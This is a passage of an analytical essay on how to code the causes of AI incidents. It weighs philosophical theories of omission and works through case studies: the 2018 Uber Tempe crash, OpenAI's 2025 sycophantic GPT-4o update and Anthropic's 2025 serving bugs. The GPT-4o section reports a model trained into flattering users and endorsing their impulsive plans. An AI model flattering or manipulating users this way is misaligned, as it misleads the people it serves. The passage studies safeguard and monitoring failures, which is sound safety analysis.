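- *Customary:* A company has always had someone review its chatbot's medical answers, and one weekend it leaves the shift empty. The empty shift is a cause of the bad advice that gets through.
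- *None of these:* A hobbyist publishes a free translation program without any review, which no law, promise or practice called for. The program's error is a cause of the insult, and the lack of review is not.

Sklet's requirement that people must have planned a barrier also excludes a passer-by who might have grabbed the robot. McGrath's account, unlike Sklet's, covers a safeguard that the law required but nobody planned. It could be very broad in practice, because a single standard is enough to make an absent safeguard count as a cause, even if other standards conflict with it. There are many voluntary guidelines for AI companies, so an annotator who accepts any of them as a standard could find one that called for almost any safeguard.

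#### Causes and conditions in law

Courts have long faced a similar problem, since they can't hold responsible everyone whose action or inaction passes the but-for test. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* distinguished causes from conditions. *Causality and Rights* illustrates the distinction with two fires. Oxygen is always present in a cinema, so it is only a condition of a fire there. But if oxygen leaks into part of a laboratory that researchers normally keep free of it, and a fire results, the oxygen is a cause.

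As Beebee describes it, Hart and Honoré's criterion for whether an omission is a cause is whether it was abnormal. She agrees with the legal scholar Jane Stapleton that this leaves out cases where duty matters more than habit. If a park ranger fails to inspect a rotten tree and it falls, she is a cause of the damage even on her first day at work, when she has no past conduct to depart from. The same would apply to a remote operator who looked away on the first day of a trial.

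A separate legal question is whether a failed safeguard makes the original fault less of a cause. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, examines Andrew Simester's view that an omission can cause an outcome, but one person's failure to prevent a harm can't relieve another person of causal responsibility for it. If annotators adopted this principle, they would never replace a robustness code with an assurance code just because an operator could have intervened, as may happen when a scheme allows only one code per incident.

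Stark thinks Simester needs to explain more fully why the law should treat omissions as causes, when it could instead treat them as an independent ground for holding people responsible for results. Safety engineers do something similar to the latter when they record failed barriers separately from the events of an accident. A watchman could be responsible for a burglary under either approach, but a court would have to find that he caused it only if the law treats omissions as causes.

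### Dependence and production

In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall argues that people disagree about omissions because "cause" has two meanings. In one sense, which he calls dependence, an event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In the other, which he calls production, the first event brings about the second through a continuous chain of events in space and time. The two usually occur together. When a robot hits a person, the robot's movement produces the injury, and the injury also depends on that movement.

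Hall uses a story about a bombing raid to show that one event can depend on another without a chain of events connecting them. Suzy flies a bomber, and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Hundreds of miles from her plane, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have received orders to attack her. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no chain of events connects the shot to the bomb. Hall calls this double prevention, because one event prevents a second event that would have prevented a third.

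Tracing dependence back through several steps can also lead to absurd conclusions. The enemy pilot's alarm clock woke him that morning. If it hadn't rung, he would not have been in the air for Billy to shoot down, and if Billy hadn't shot him down, the bombing would have failed. The alarm clock would therefore seem to be a cause of the bombing, although it only endangered it. Hall concludes that causes can be linked in a chain only if each one produces the next. An investigator who lists everything on which each failure depended, and everything on which those things depended, can easily include things that, like the alarm clock, did not help produce the failure.

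For the delivery robot, the distinction between production and dependence separates the two factors, which the but-for test couldn't do. The robot's movement produced the injury. The injury depended on the operator's inattention, but no physical process ran from the operator's chair to the glass door. Hall regards production as the more central idea of causation, which supports the engineers' habit of separating the failed barrier from the event it should have stopped. He keeps dependence too, because it matters for explanations and decisions. Hitchcock (2007) notes that some philosophers, "but by no means all", think omissions can involve dependence without causation. Hall would agree with them only if causation means production.

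Double prevention includes both attacks on safeguards and accidents that disable them. Suppose a program blocks dangerous commands from an AI agent, but a faulty software update crashes the program and the agent then deletes a customer's files. The update prevented the program from preventing the deletion, so the deletion depended on the update, but the agent's command produced it.

In *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, Skow (2023) argues that interrupting something that is already preventing an event causes the event, whereas disabling it in advance does not. On this view, the update caused the deletion if the program was already blocking a stream of deletion commands when the update crashed it. If the update crashed the program the night before the commands arrived, it wasn't a cause. Disabling a monitor that waits for trouble will usually be like the second case, and unlocking a door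 that someone is pushing against will usually be like the first. The timing may matter philosophically, but there seems to be little reason for an incident database to put the two crashes in different categories, since the company needs to fix the same update in both.

Production also has a drawback for coding, because many AI faults are omissions. Suppose a program that screens X-rays misses a tumour, a radiologist misses it too, and the patient dies. The tumour produced the death, and the program and the radiologist were both safeguards. Yet most annotators would call the program's mistake the AI failure and treat only the radiologist as a safeguard. The delivery robot's failure to recognise the door is also an omission, and only its continued driving counts as production. When an AI system's job is to detect something, production alone won't identify the initiating fault, so a coding scheme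 needs a convention about where the sequence begins.

### Ranking the causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists the difference between causes and background conditions among the main questions about causation. On one approach, the difference depends on what the person asking takes for granted.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie analysed a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the effect. In the robot's case, such a set might include the robot's error, the person behind the door, the inattentive operator and the broken bumper. Each is a cause, because the others would not have been enough. Mackie added that people assess causes against a background, which he called a causal field, and that nothing in the background is a candidate cause.

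Which event someone calls the cause can depend on what they treat as background. The operators in the example fleet caught 900 of its 1,000 errors, so someone who takes the errors for granted and asks why some led to injury will point to the moments when an operator wasn't looking. But operators also look away many times when the robots are driving well. Someone who takes that for granted and asks why one of those moments ended in injury will point to the robot's error. The two people agree about what happened but are answering different questions, and an annotator can't tell from a field labelled "cause" which one to answer.

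Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock proposed a way to rank causes by how normal things would have been without them. For each candidate, they consider an alternative in which it was different and the harm did not occur. A candidate ranks higher if its alternative is more normal. The delivery robot has two such alternatives:

1. The robot recognises the door while the operator is looking away.
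2. The robot fails to recognise the door, but the operator is watching and stops it.

In an established service, errors are rare and operators often glance away. A robot working correctly is then more normal than an operator watching constantly, so the robot's error ranks as the main cause. During the trial of a prototype, the company expects errors and orders the operator to watch constantly. A watching operator is then more normal than an error-free robot, so the operator's lapse ranks higher. The ranking can reverse even though the robot and the operator behave the same way in both cases. An investigator who names failed supervision as the probable cause of a crash may be making this kind of comparison.

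Experiments suggest that many people make such judgements. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008) gave 18 students a story about a university department where the receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them but professors are not, though in practice both do. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and the receptionist then has none left when she needs to write down an important message. The students rated how far they agreed that each person had caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant.

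Both people had done the same thing, and professors in the story regularly took pens, so the rule seems to have made the difference. The sample was small, though, and the story was about actions, not omissions. The students may also have understood "caused the problem" as a question about whose fault it was. Henne (2019) develops several norm-based accounts of omissions but ends with reasons to doubt such accounts.

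*Absence and Abnormality* raises another objection to norm-based accounts, arguing that double-prevention mechanisms like the gun are counterexamples to two influential versions. When a gun fires properly, the catch moves as its designer intended, so nothing abnormal has happened to it. Yet its absence seems to be part of what causes the shot. The same is true of the robot's brakes when the operator cuts the current. If the objection is right, norms may describe which failures people complain about without determining which absences are causes.

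### Norms in a causal code

An annotator's record of the delivery robot's accident would differ considerably from one theory to another. The table adds a second operator, whom the company never planned to employ and no rule required:

| View | Robot drives at the door | Assigned operator looks away | No second operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Beebee | Cause | Part of an explanation | Part of an explanation |
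| McGrath | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Hall, dependence | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Hall, production | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

Philosophers are unlikely to agree on one row soon. *Metaphysics of Causation* (Kistler, 2025) surveys the main theories and finds that none fully analyses causation in other terms, though some separate useful concepts such as total and contributing causes. All five rows include the robot's movement and differ only about the absences, so an annotator can move the absences to another field without losing anything the theories agree is a cause.

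If annotators want a causal code for missing safeguards, only McGrath's view lets them count some missing safeguards as causes without counting endlessly many. They would code a missing safeguard as a cause only if it was required, promised or customary. To apply this rule, they would have to look for evidence beyond the harm itself, such as a regulation, a safety plan or a record of past practice. CSETv0's "adequately" doesn't direct them to such evidence.

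One objection is that this turns a causal code into a judgement of blame. An English case shows how that can happen. A driver named Hughes was driving safely but without insurance when a car on the wrong side of the road hit him head-on, and the other driver died. Prosecutors charged Hughes with causing death by driving while uninsured. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that he had not caused the death, because causing it required some element of fault in how he controlled the car. The result seems fair, but the court reached it by including fault in the meaning of "cause". If a database's annotators did the same, its causal codes would no longer be independent evidence about who was to blame, because the annotators would have judged blame before choosing the code.

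McGrath replies that norms need not be moral. A crashed monitoring program has failed to do what it was designed to do, and an annotator can say so without blaming the program or anyone else. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) tested a similar case with a story about a machine that short-circuits if two wires touch its battery at the same time. Only one of the wires is supposed to touch the battery. When both touched it, participants were more inclined to name the misplaced wire as the cause, even though it had broken no moral norm.

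This answers the charge of blame better than it answers Beebee's complaint that norms vary. Suppose a law requiring human review of machine translations takes effect in January. If the same insult went out unreviewed in December and again in January, the missing review would count as a cause only in January. A chart would then show a sudden rise in supervision failures even if no company had changed its conduct. Promises have a similar effect. If a service promises human review but misses one text, the missing review would count as a cause of the failure. It would not count for a competitor that promises no review and does none, so the more careful company would look worse.

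Naming the law or promise that called for the review in each entry would reduce this problem. Analysts could then separate the incidents in which the standard changed from those in which the conduct changed. They could also compare the two translation services by whether anyone reviewed the text, which doesn't depend on norms.

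## Failed supervision as the main cause, and the 2018 Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) gives the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, even though the software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. The investigators' reasons for this finding make up much of the case for treating an assurance failure as a cause.

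### The last six seconds

The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving software. It was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road with a 45 mph limit. The operator, who was alone in the vehicle, had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The SUV's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software then changed its mind about her repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
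|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travels along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travels along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the SUV's lane |
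| 1.2 | Bicycle | Is in the SUV's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its class and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It therefore treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects, most of which appeared stationary at first. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, as she did.

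The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for harder or more sudden braking than the software's normal limits allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second so that the system could check the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the vehicle brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

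After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even if hard braking would have made the crash less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The operator had looked down about six seconds before impact, towards where she had put her phone. According to her phone records, the phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

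### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped

The operator's inattention was a but-for cause of the death only if an attentive operator would have prevented it. Police officers recreated the scene four nights later, and the officer driving the SUV could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. NTSB investigators found that nothing would have blocked the operator's view of Herzberg in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

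A rough calculation supports them. The police estimated that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. From 44 mph, or about 20 metres per second, it would need about 22 metres to stop. If the operator took 1.5 seconds to react, it would travel another 30 metres before braking, for a total of 52 metres. At its actual speed, the SUV covered the last 52 metres in about 2.6 seconds, and Herzberg was in view for more than twice that long.

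NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see considerably more than the SUV's forward-facing camera had recorded. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact. An annotator with only the video would have to conclude that even an attentive operator had too little time to stop, and so was never a barrier against this collision. Annotators of AI incidents seldom have anyone to make such a site visit for them.

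It would also have made a difference if the software had braked immediately. When the software detected the emergency, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact and could in theory have stopped in about 21. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the SUV might still have hit Herzberg, but much more slowly. The silent one-second delay was therefore a but-for cause of at least the crash's severity, separate from the software's misclassification and the operator's inattention.

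### How different schemes record the crash

Besides the probable cause, the NTSB listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk with drugs in her blood, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The misclassification appears in the detailed findings rather than the probable cause statement, as a software limitation whose risk Uber had not adequately managed.

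The AI Incident Database entry for the crash has a machine-assigned code from the MIT risk taxonomy. The code is "lack of capability or robustness", with AI as the main cause. The taxonomy has a separate domain for human-computer interaction, but the entry has room for only one domain, so the code leaves out the operator. The code and the agency's statement of probable cause have no factor in common. The entry also gives the timing as "post-deployment", although the vehicle was a prototype under test, which matters to anyone who ranks causes by what is normal.

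The same page lists CSETv0 and Pittaras and McGregor's Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) among the schemes applied to the crash, but it doesn't show their codes. The crash would fit the CSETv0 definitions of both robustness and assurance failures. It would also fit the definition of a specification failure if that is read broadly enough to treat any crash as a mismatch between behaviour and intention.

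| Record | Software misclassifies Herzberg | Operator looks away |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB's statement of probable cause | Not mentioned | Probable cause |
| MIT code | Main cause | Not recorded |
| CSETv0 definitions | Robustness | Assurance |
| Barrier analysis | Initiating fault | Failed barrier |

Annotators who rely on the press could reach either of the first two results, depending on what they read. Of the 25 reports on the crash in the AI Incident Database, six have headlines about the operator watching a television show, and four have headlines that blame the technology. The NTSB's own report is not among the 25. Two weeks before the agency announced its conclusion, *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers* (Beene and Levin, 2019) described the documents that investigators had just released. The article mentions the software in the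 headline but the operator's video only in the seventh paragraph or later, although both facts come from the same investigation.

### What a probable cause is for

Congress requires the NTSB to determine the probable causes of transport accidents and to recommend ways to prevent more of them. "Probable cause" has a different meaning here than in American criminal law, where it means sufficient grounds for an arrest or a search. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages over the accidents.

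An agency with this task has reasons to prefer a cause that someone can act on. Its six recommendations after the Tempe crash all concerned oversight and safety management, not better recognition of pedestrians. It asked the federal road safety regulator to require safety reports from companies that test automated vehicles, and to check that their plans include adequate monitoring of operators. It asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test, with a plan for inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. It asked an association of state officials to urge other states to do the same, and it asked Uber to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety.

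This emphasis makes sense for experimental software. NTSB expected such software to fail and reasoned that the danger to the public depended on the safeguards around it. Uber had also revised its software by the time the report appeared. Discarding an object's earlier positions may have been a problem only in Uber's software, but every company that tests with a human operator has to keep the operator attentive, so a finding about supervision applies to the whole industry.

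These reasons justify a choice of what to recommend, but they don't show that the operator's inattention contributed more to Herzberg's death than the misclassification did. The recommendations also don't follow closely from the stated probable cause, which is an act by one employee. All six went to organisations and correspond to the contributing factors.

"Human error" is also a very broad finding. In testimony to the US Senate about the Tempe investigation, the NTSB linked the large majority of the 36,560 deaths on American roads in 2018 directly to human error. A description that fits most fatal crashes does little to explain what was distinctive about one of them, much as "a safeguard did not stop it" does little to explain a harmful AI incident. The more useful findings concern why the operator was looking at her phone and why nothing else stopped the vehicle.

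### Leveson's control model

Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a stronger argument for treating failed supervision as a cause. She rejects the idea that accidents are chains of events with barriers between them. In 2004 she proposed an alternative called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which is the basis of CAST, the second method that the Buncefield team tried. In STAMP, safety is a problem of control, and an analysis proceeds roughly as follows:

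1. Identify the *safety constraints*, the limits within which the system has to stay. One constraint on a self-driving car is that it must not drive into people.
2. Identify the *controllers* that enforce each constraint. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. Controllers form a hierarchy, in which managers control operators and regulators control companies.
3. Trace the *feedback* that tells each controller what is happening below it. Sensors give feedback to software, and audits give it to managers.
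4. Work out each controller's *process model*, its picture of the thing it controls. A program's model is in its code and data, and a person's is in their head. A controller with a wrong model can make a decision that is reasonable in light of the model and still dangerous.
5. Explain the accident as *inadequate control*. Some controller failed to take a necessary action, took an unsafe one, acted at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late.

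Under this model, accidents can happen even when every component works. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its landing legs jolted their sensors as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The jolt was normal for the legs, and the software followed its written requirements. An investigator would have trouble finding a broken part or a failed barrier, but could easily identify the wrong process model.

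Leveson makes two further objections to chains of events. An investigator can always trace a chain further back, so the choice of an initiating event is partly arbitrary. Barriers are also less separate than they look in a diagram. One cause, such as pressure to meet a schedule, can weaken every barrier in Reason's Swiss cheese model at once. She also sees an operator's error as a product of the conditions in which the operator works.

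### The crash as inadequate control

Applied to Tempe, the model gives at least four controllers:

| Controller | What it had to do | Feedback | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Avoid people and objects | Radar, lidar (a laser sensor) and cameras | It modelled one moving person as a series of new objects |
| Operator | Take over in an emergency | Her view of the road, and an alert 0.2 seconds before impact | She was looking at her phone |
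| Uber's managers | Keep operators attentive | Video from a camera facing the operator | They rarely watched it |
| State of Arizona | Protect the public during testing | None specific to safety from companies testing with a person on board | It had no process for approving tests |

All four rows have the same form. The software and the operator were both controllers of the same vehicle, both had access to evidence that Herzberg was there, and neither acted on it in time. The table does not classify the software's error as the cause and the operator's as a failed barrier. If an annotator accepts this description, they can no longer separate initiating faults from safeguards, and "could not be adequately monitored or controlled" becomes a fair summary of the accident itself.

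The control model also explains the operator's position better than a probable cause limited to her phone use. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each vehicle. The second sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and made notes on how the software behaved. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more test vehicles. Beene and Levin note that General Motors' Cruise still used two people. Uber's remaining operator now had a legitimate reason to look down at a screen, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she looked at her phone instead. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its data show no interaction.

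Uber's managers could check what operators were doing by reviewing videos of them, but the NTSB reports that they did so infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The company's policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle, but it dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the others. The investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed a video of the operator in the Tempe crash.

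The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The SUV avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they may overstate the system's performance, but the difference from the actual impact speed of 39 mph is large. A barrier analysis would record the braking system as a barrier that Uber had removed. A STAMP analysis, which draws on control theory, would add that Uber removed it because two controllers, each sound on its own, could not safely share one set of brakes.

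### Over-reliance on automation

The barrier model is harder to apply to the way reliable automation changes the people who supervise it. The operator had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. On the final trip, she looked down at the centre console for 34% of the time the SUV was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. Nothing happened during that look, or during nearly all the others. NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

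Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, draw on research about organisations to describe the same pattern on a larger scale. A good safety record makes people complacent, and they come to treat departures from the rules as normal. The researcher Scott Snook called the result "practical drift", in which local practice slowly separates from written procedure. Uber's written procedure required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but Uber tolerated departures from it, at least until somebody complained.

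Complacency matters for the arithmetic of faults and safeguards. Suppose that better software cuts the delivery robots' errors from 1,000 a year to 100. If the operators still miss a tenth of them and the bumper still fails in a fifth of those cases, injuries fall from 20 a year to two:

100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2

But operators who rarely see an error may stop expecting one. If they now miss half of the errors, there are 10 injuries:

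100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10

Although the software is ten times better, the streets are only twice as safe. The operators are inattentive partly because the software is reliable, so it is misleading to picture them as a fixed barrier behind it. Engineers therefore can't treat the fault rate and the miss rate as separate and improve them one at a time.

On this view, the design of the automation contributed to the operator looking away. Anyone who records her lapse as a chance hole in a barrier will miss what may be the best remedy, which is to change the operator's job. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each vehicle, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. These measures are based on the assumption that anyone watching a reliable machine will drift.

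### Why the software's error still needs its own record

A barrier theorist can accept nearly all of this and still insist on a separate entry for the misclassification. The best evidence is that Uber went on to change its software as well as its supervision of operators. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked immediately in an emergency, even if braking could only soften the impact. The software's failure to recognise a pedestrian and the operator's failure to watch the road needed separate fixes.

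Either set of changes might have saved Herzberg without the other. Uber simulated the crash with its revised software and reported that the SUV would have classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than four seconds before impact, without the operator's help. Uber had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is even approximately right, a database that recorded only failed supervision would have left out the information engineers most needed. The omission would be worse for a company that intended to remove the operator, because nobody would be there to catch a misclassification.

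STAMP doesn't really contradict this. The software's faulty process model has its own row in the table of controllers, and a competent analyst would describe it in detail. Leveson objects to calling one row the cause and another a barrier. Anyone counting accidents can record the rows separately without deciding which label fits each.

The control model also creates a problem for coding incidents. STAMP defines accidents as the result of inadequate control, so a code for inadequate control would apply to every accident. Like the code for an unsuccessful safeguard, it would not distinguish one accident from another. The informative part of a STAMP analysis is which controller failed and how, which takes several fields to record. Leveson's theory therefore doesn't support ticking "assurance" on every incident, since that single code would leave out those details.

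The model is also arbitrary in the way that Leveson finds chains of events to be, because an analyst has to decide where the hierarchy of controllers ends. The table could include the federal regulator, which had set no safety standards for automated driving systems. It could also include the city of Tempe, whose wide median had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath and led to the edge of the road, beside signs that told people not to cross. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks. Each addition suggests another remedy, which is useful in an investigation, but a database needs a rule for where to stop, whichever theory its designers prefer.

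Williams and Yampolskiy go further than Leveson by looking at the properties of a system near an accident instead of seeking a root cause. They draw on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. On this view, another safeguard can make matters worse by adding complexity. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and confused the operators. This is a good reason to be wary of adding another monitor after every accident. But looking at system properties doesn't help annotators choose codes, because a property such as tight coupling is also present when nothing goes wrong.

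### When supervision is the primary function

The barrier theorist's reply works only if supervision is a backup, and sometimes it isn't. With ordinary cruise control, it is still the driver's job to notice pedestrians and brake for them. If the driver doesn't brake, that failure starts the accident, and nobody would describe it as the failure of a barrier behind the cruise control.

One way to tell the two situations apart is to imagine the design without the supervisor. If the system still has a means of performing the function, the supervisor is a backup and a lapse is a failed barrier. If it doesn't, supervision is the primary control and a lapse can be the initiating fault. The delivery robot's operator is a backup while the robot steers itself, but becomes the primary controller if the company has the operator steer by hand across busy junctions.

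The Tempe operator had both roles, depending on the function:

| Function | What the software could do | Operator's role |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid ordinary obstacles | Steer, slow down or brake within its limits | Backup |
| Anticipate people crossing away from a crosswalk | Very little, because its designers had made no provision for them | Largely primary |
| Brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash | Nothing, by design | Primary |

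The middle row is the most revealing, because Uber knew about the hazard and prepared its employees for it. It trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly so that they would learn to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Yet the software had no way of expecting a pedestrian to cross there. It could in principle predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's speed, but only if it consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. For people in her position, the operator was closer to the main protection than to a backup.

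The bottom row gives the best argument for counting assurance as a cause. NTSB describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. The software was designed not to brake hard for an unavoidable collision, which left a vital function to the operator, but the system did not alert her when she was needed. Among the three codes in CSETv0, only assurance describes this defect. It was not a specification failure, because the software did what its designers intended, or a robustness failure, because no unusual input made it malfunction. The defect also lay within the AI system, as the field's name requires.

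Uber made the operator's task even harder by expecting her to intervene only when a collision was truly imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. The software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact and gave no alert for the first second. Only an operator who had been watching the road all along, rather than relying on the software for a warning, could have intervened in time. Uber had given less attention to keeping her watching than to any other part of the system.

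Assigning a function to a supervisor on paper therefore does not by itself make the supervisor its primary controller. Otherwise, a company could turn every product error into a supervision failure by stating in the manual that the customer is responsible for catching it. The supervisor also needs the information, time and means to act. An annotator can check for these using the same comparison of response times that identifies a real barrier. If they are missing, the function had no effective controller, and whoever designed the arrangement is responsible for the defect.

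The Tempe operator had enough time and a clear enough view to prevent the crash if she had already been watching the road. Her single lapse of attention was both a failed barrier against the misclassification and a failure of primary control over emergency braking. The silent delay was a separate defect that Uber could have removed without changing anything about the operator.

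## The fault and the missed detection in AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

The NTSB could read the Tempe vehicle's data and visit the road, but when something goes wrong inside an AI company's own computers, the company usually writes the only detailed account. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 have accounts detailed enough to identify the initiating fault, the safeguards in its path and how each one performed. Outside investigators also examined one of the four incidents.

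### An over-agreeable update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to score higher. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

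The initiating fault was a specification failure. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The reward signals shaped the model's goals, and those goals went wrong because the main signal was weakened. Since that signal had restrained flattery, an analyst could also record it as a failed barrier, but this would count the weakening twice.

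| Safeguard | What happened | State |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests before release | Results looked good, but no test measured sycophancy | Ineffective against this fault |
| Trial with a small group of users | The users seemed to like the model | Ineffective, and misleading |
| Expert testers | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off | Gave a weak warning |
| Launch decision | OpenAI released the update despite the warning | Failed |
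| Monitoring after release | Staff recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April | Worked |
| Withdrawal | OpenAI restored the old version from 28 April, which took about a day | Limited the harm |

The user trial was not independent of the fault, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had added to the training rewards. A model that has learned to please the people who give those ratings will do well in the trial because of its fault. The good result then gave OpenAI a reason to launch, so the trial did more damage than no trial would have.

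The testers had vague concerns about the model's behaviour, but OpenAI had no rule that let such concerns stop a release. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In barrier terms, the testers could detect a problem but had no means of acting on it. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression.

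An assurance code would add nothing to this record. After release, OpenAI noticed the problem within about three days and withdrew the update. All the safeguards that failed were applied before release, and weak testing does not meet the incident-coding definition of an assurance failure.

All the evidence that the safeguards failed comes from OpenAI, which published it only after giving a shorter explanation earlier the same week. That first explanation was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Willison quoted this in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and called the post relatively thin. Anyone classifying the incident from that passage would have learned about the fault but not about the testers.

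### Three bugs in the systems that run Claude

Some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, received worse answers than usual in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives three causes, all in the software and servers that run the models:

- From 5 August, the system sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of the model's requests.
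- From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally made models choose very unlikely text, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer.
- New code in the last week of August exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. The bug could remove the most probable next word from the model's options.

None of these is a specification failure, because Claude was not pursuing a different goal. They count as robustness failures only if a model's "surroundings" include its servers. They are ordinary software defects of the kind any online service could have, and CSETv0 has no value for them. An annotator who thinks robustness doesn't fit might choose assurance because it is the one left.

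Anthropic explains the slow detection in a separate section. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but staff couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected the increase to a routine change made that day. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations. Those rules are a risk-influencing factor. Anthropic adopted them to protect users, so the slower debugging is closer to an assumed risk than to an oversight.

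Better tests would not have prevented Anthropic's routing bug, but they might have revealed it before 29 August, while it still affected under 1% of requests. Slow detection therefore increased the harm but did not start it. Anthropic did not begin deploying a fix until 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared.

An assurance code would be accurate, because Anthropic could not adequately monitor its models' quality for about a month. But the code would not show how long the problem lasted, or that one weakness in testing let three faults through. If a database recorded the bugs as three incidents, it would count that weakness as three assurance failures.

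In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a problem related to the compiler bug, and it happened to hide the bug as well. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The removal passes the but-for test, but nobody had planned the workaround as protection against the compiler bug, which was still unknown. Under Sklet's definition it was therefore not a barrier against that bug, just as the parked van was not a barrier against the delivery robot. The removal belongs in the history of the fault, as the event that activated it.

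### The attack on Hugging Face

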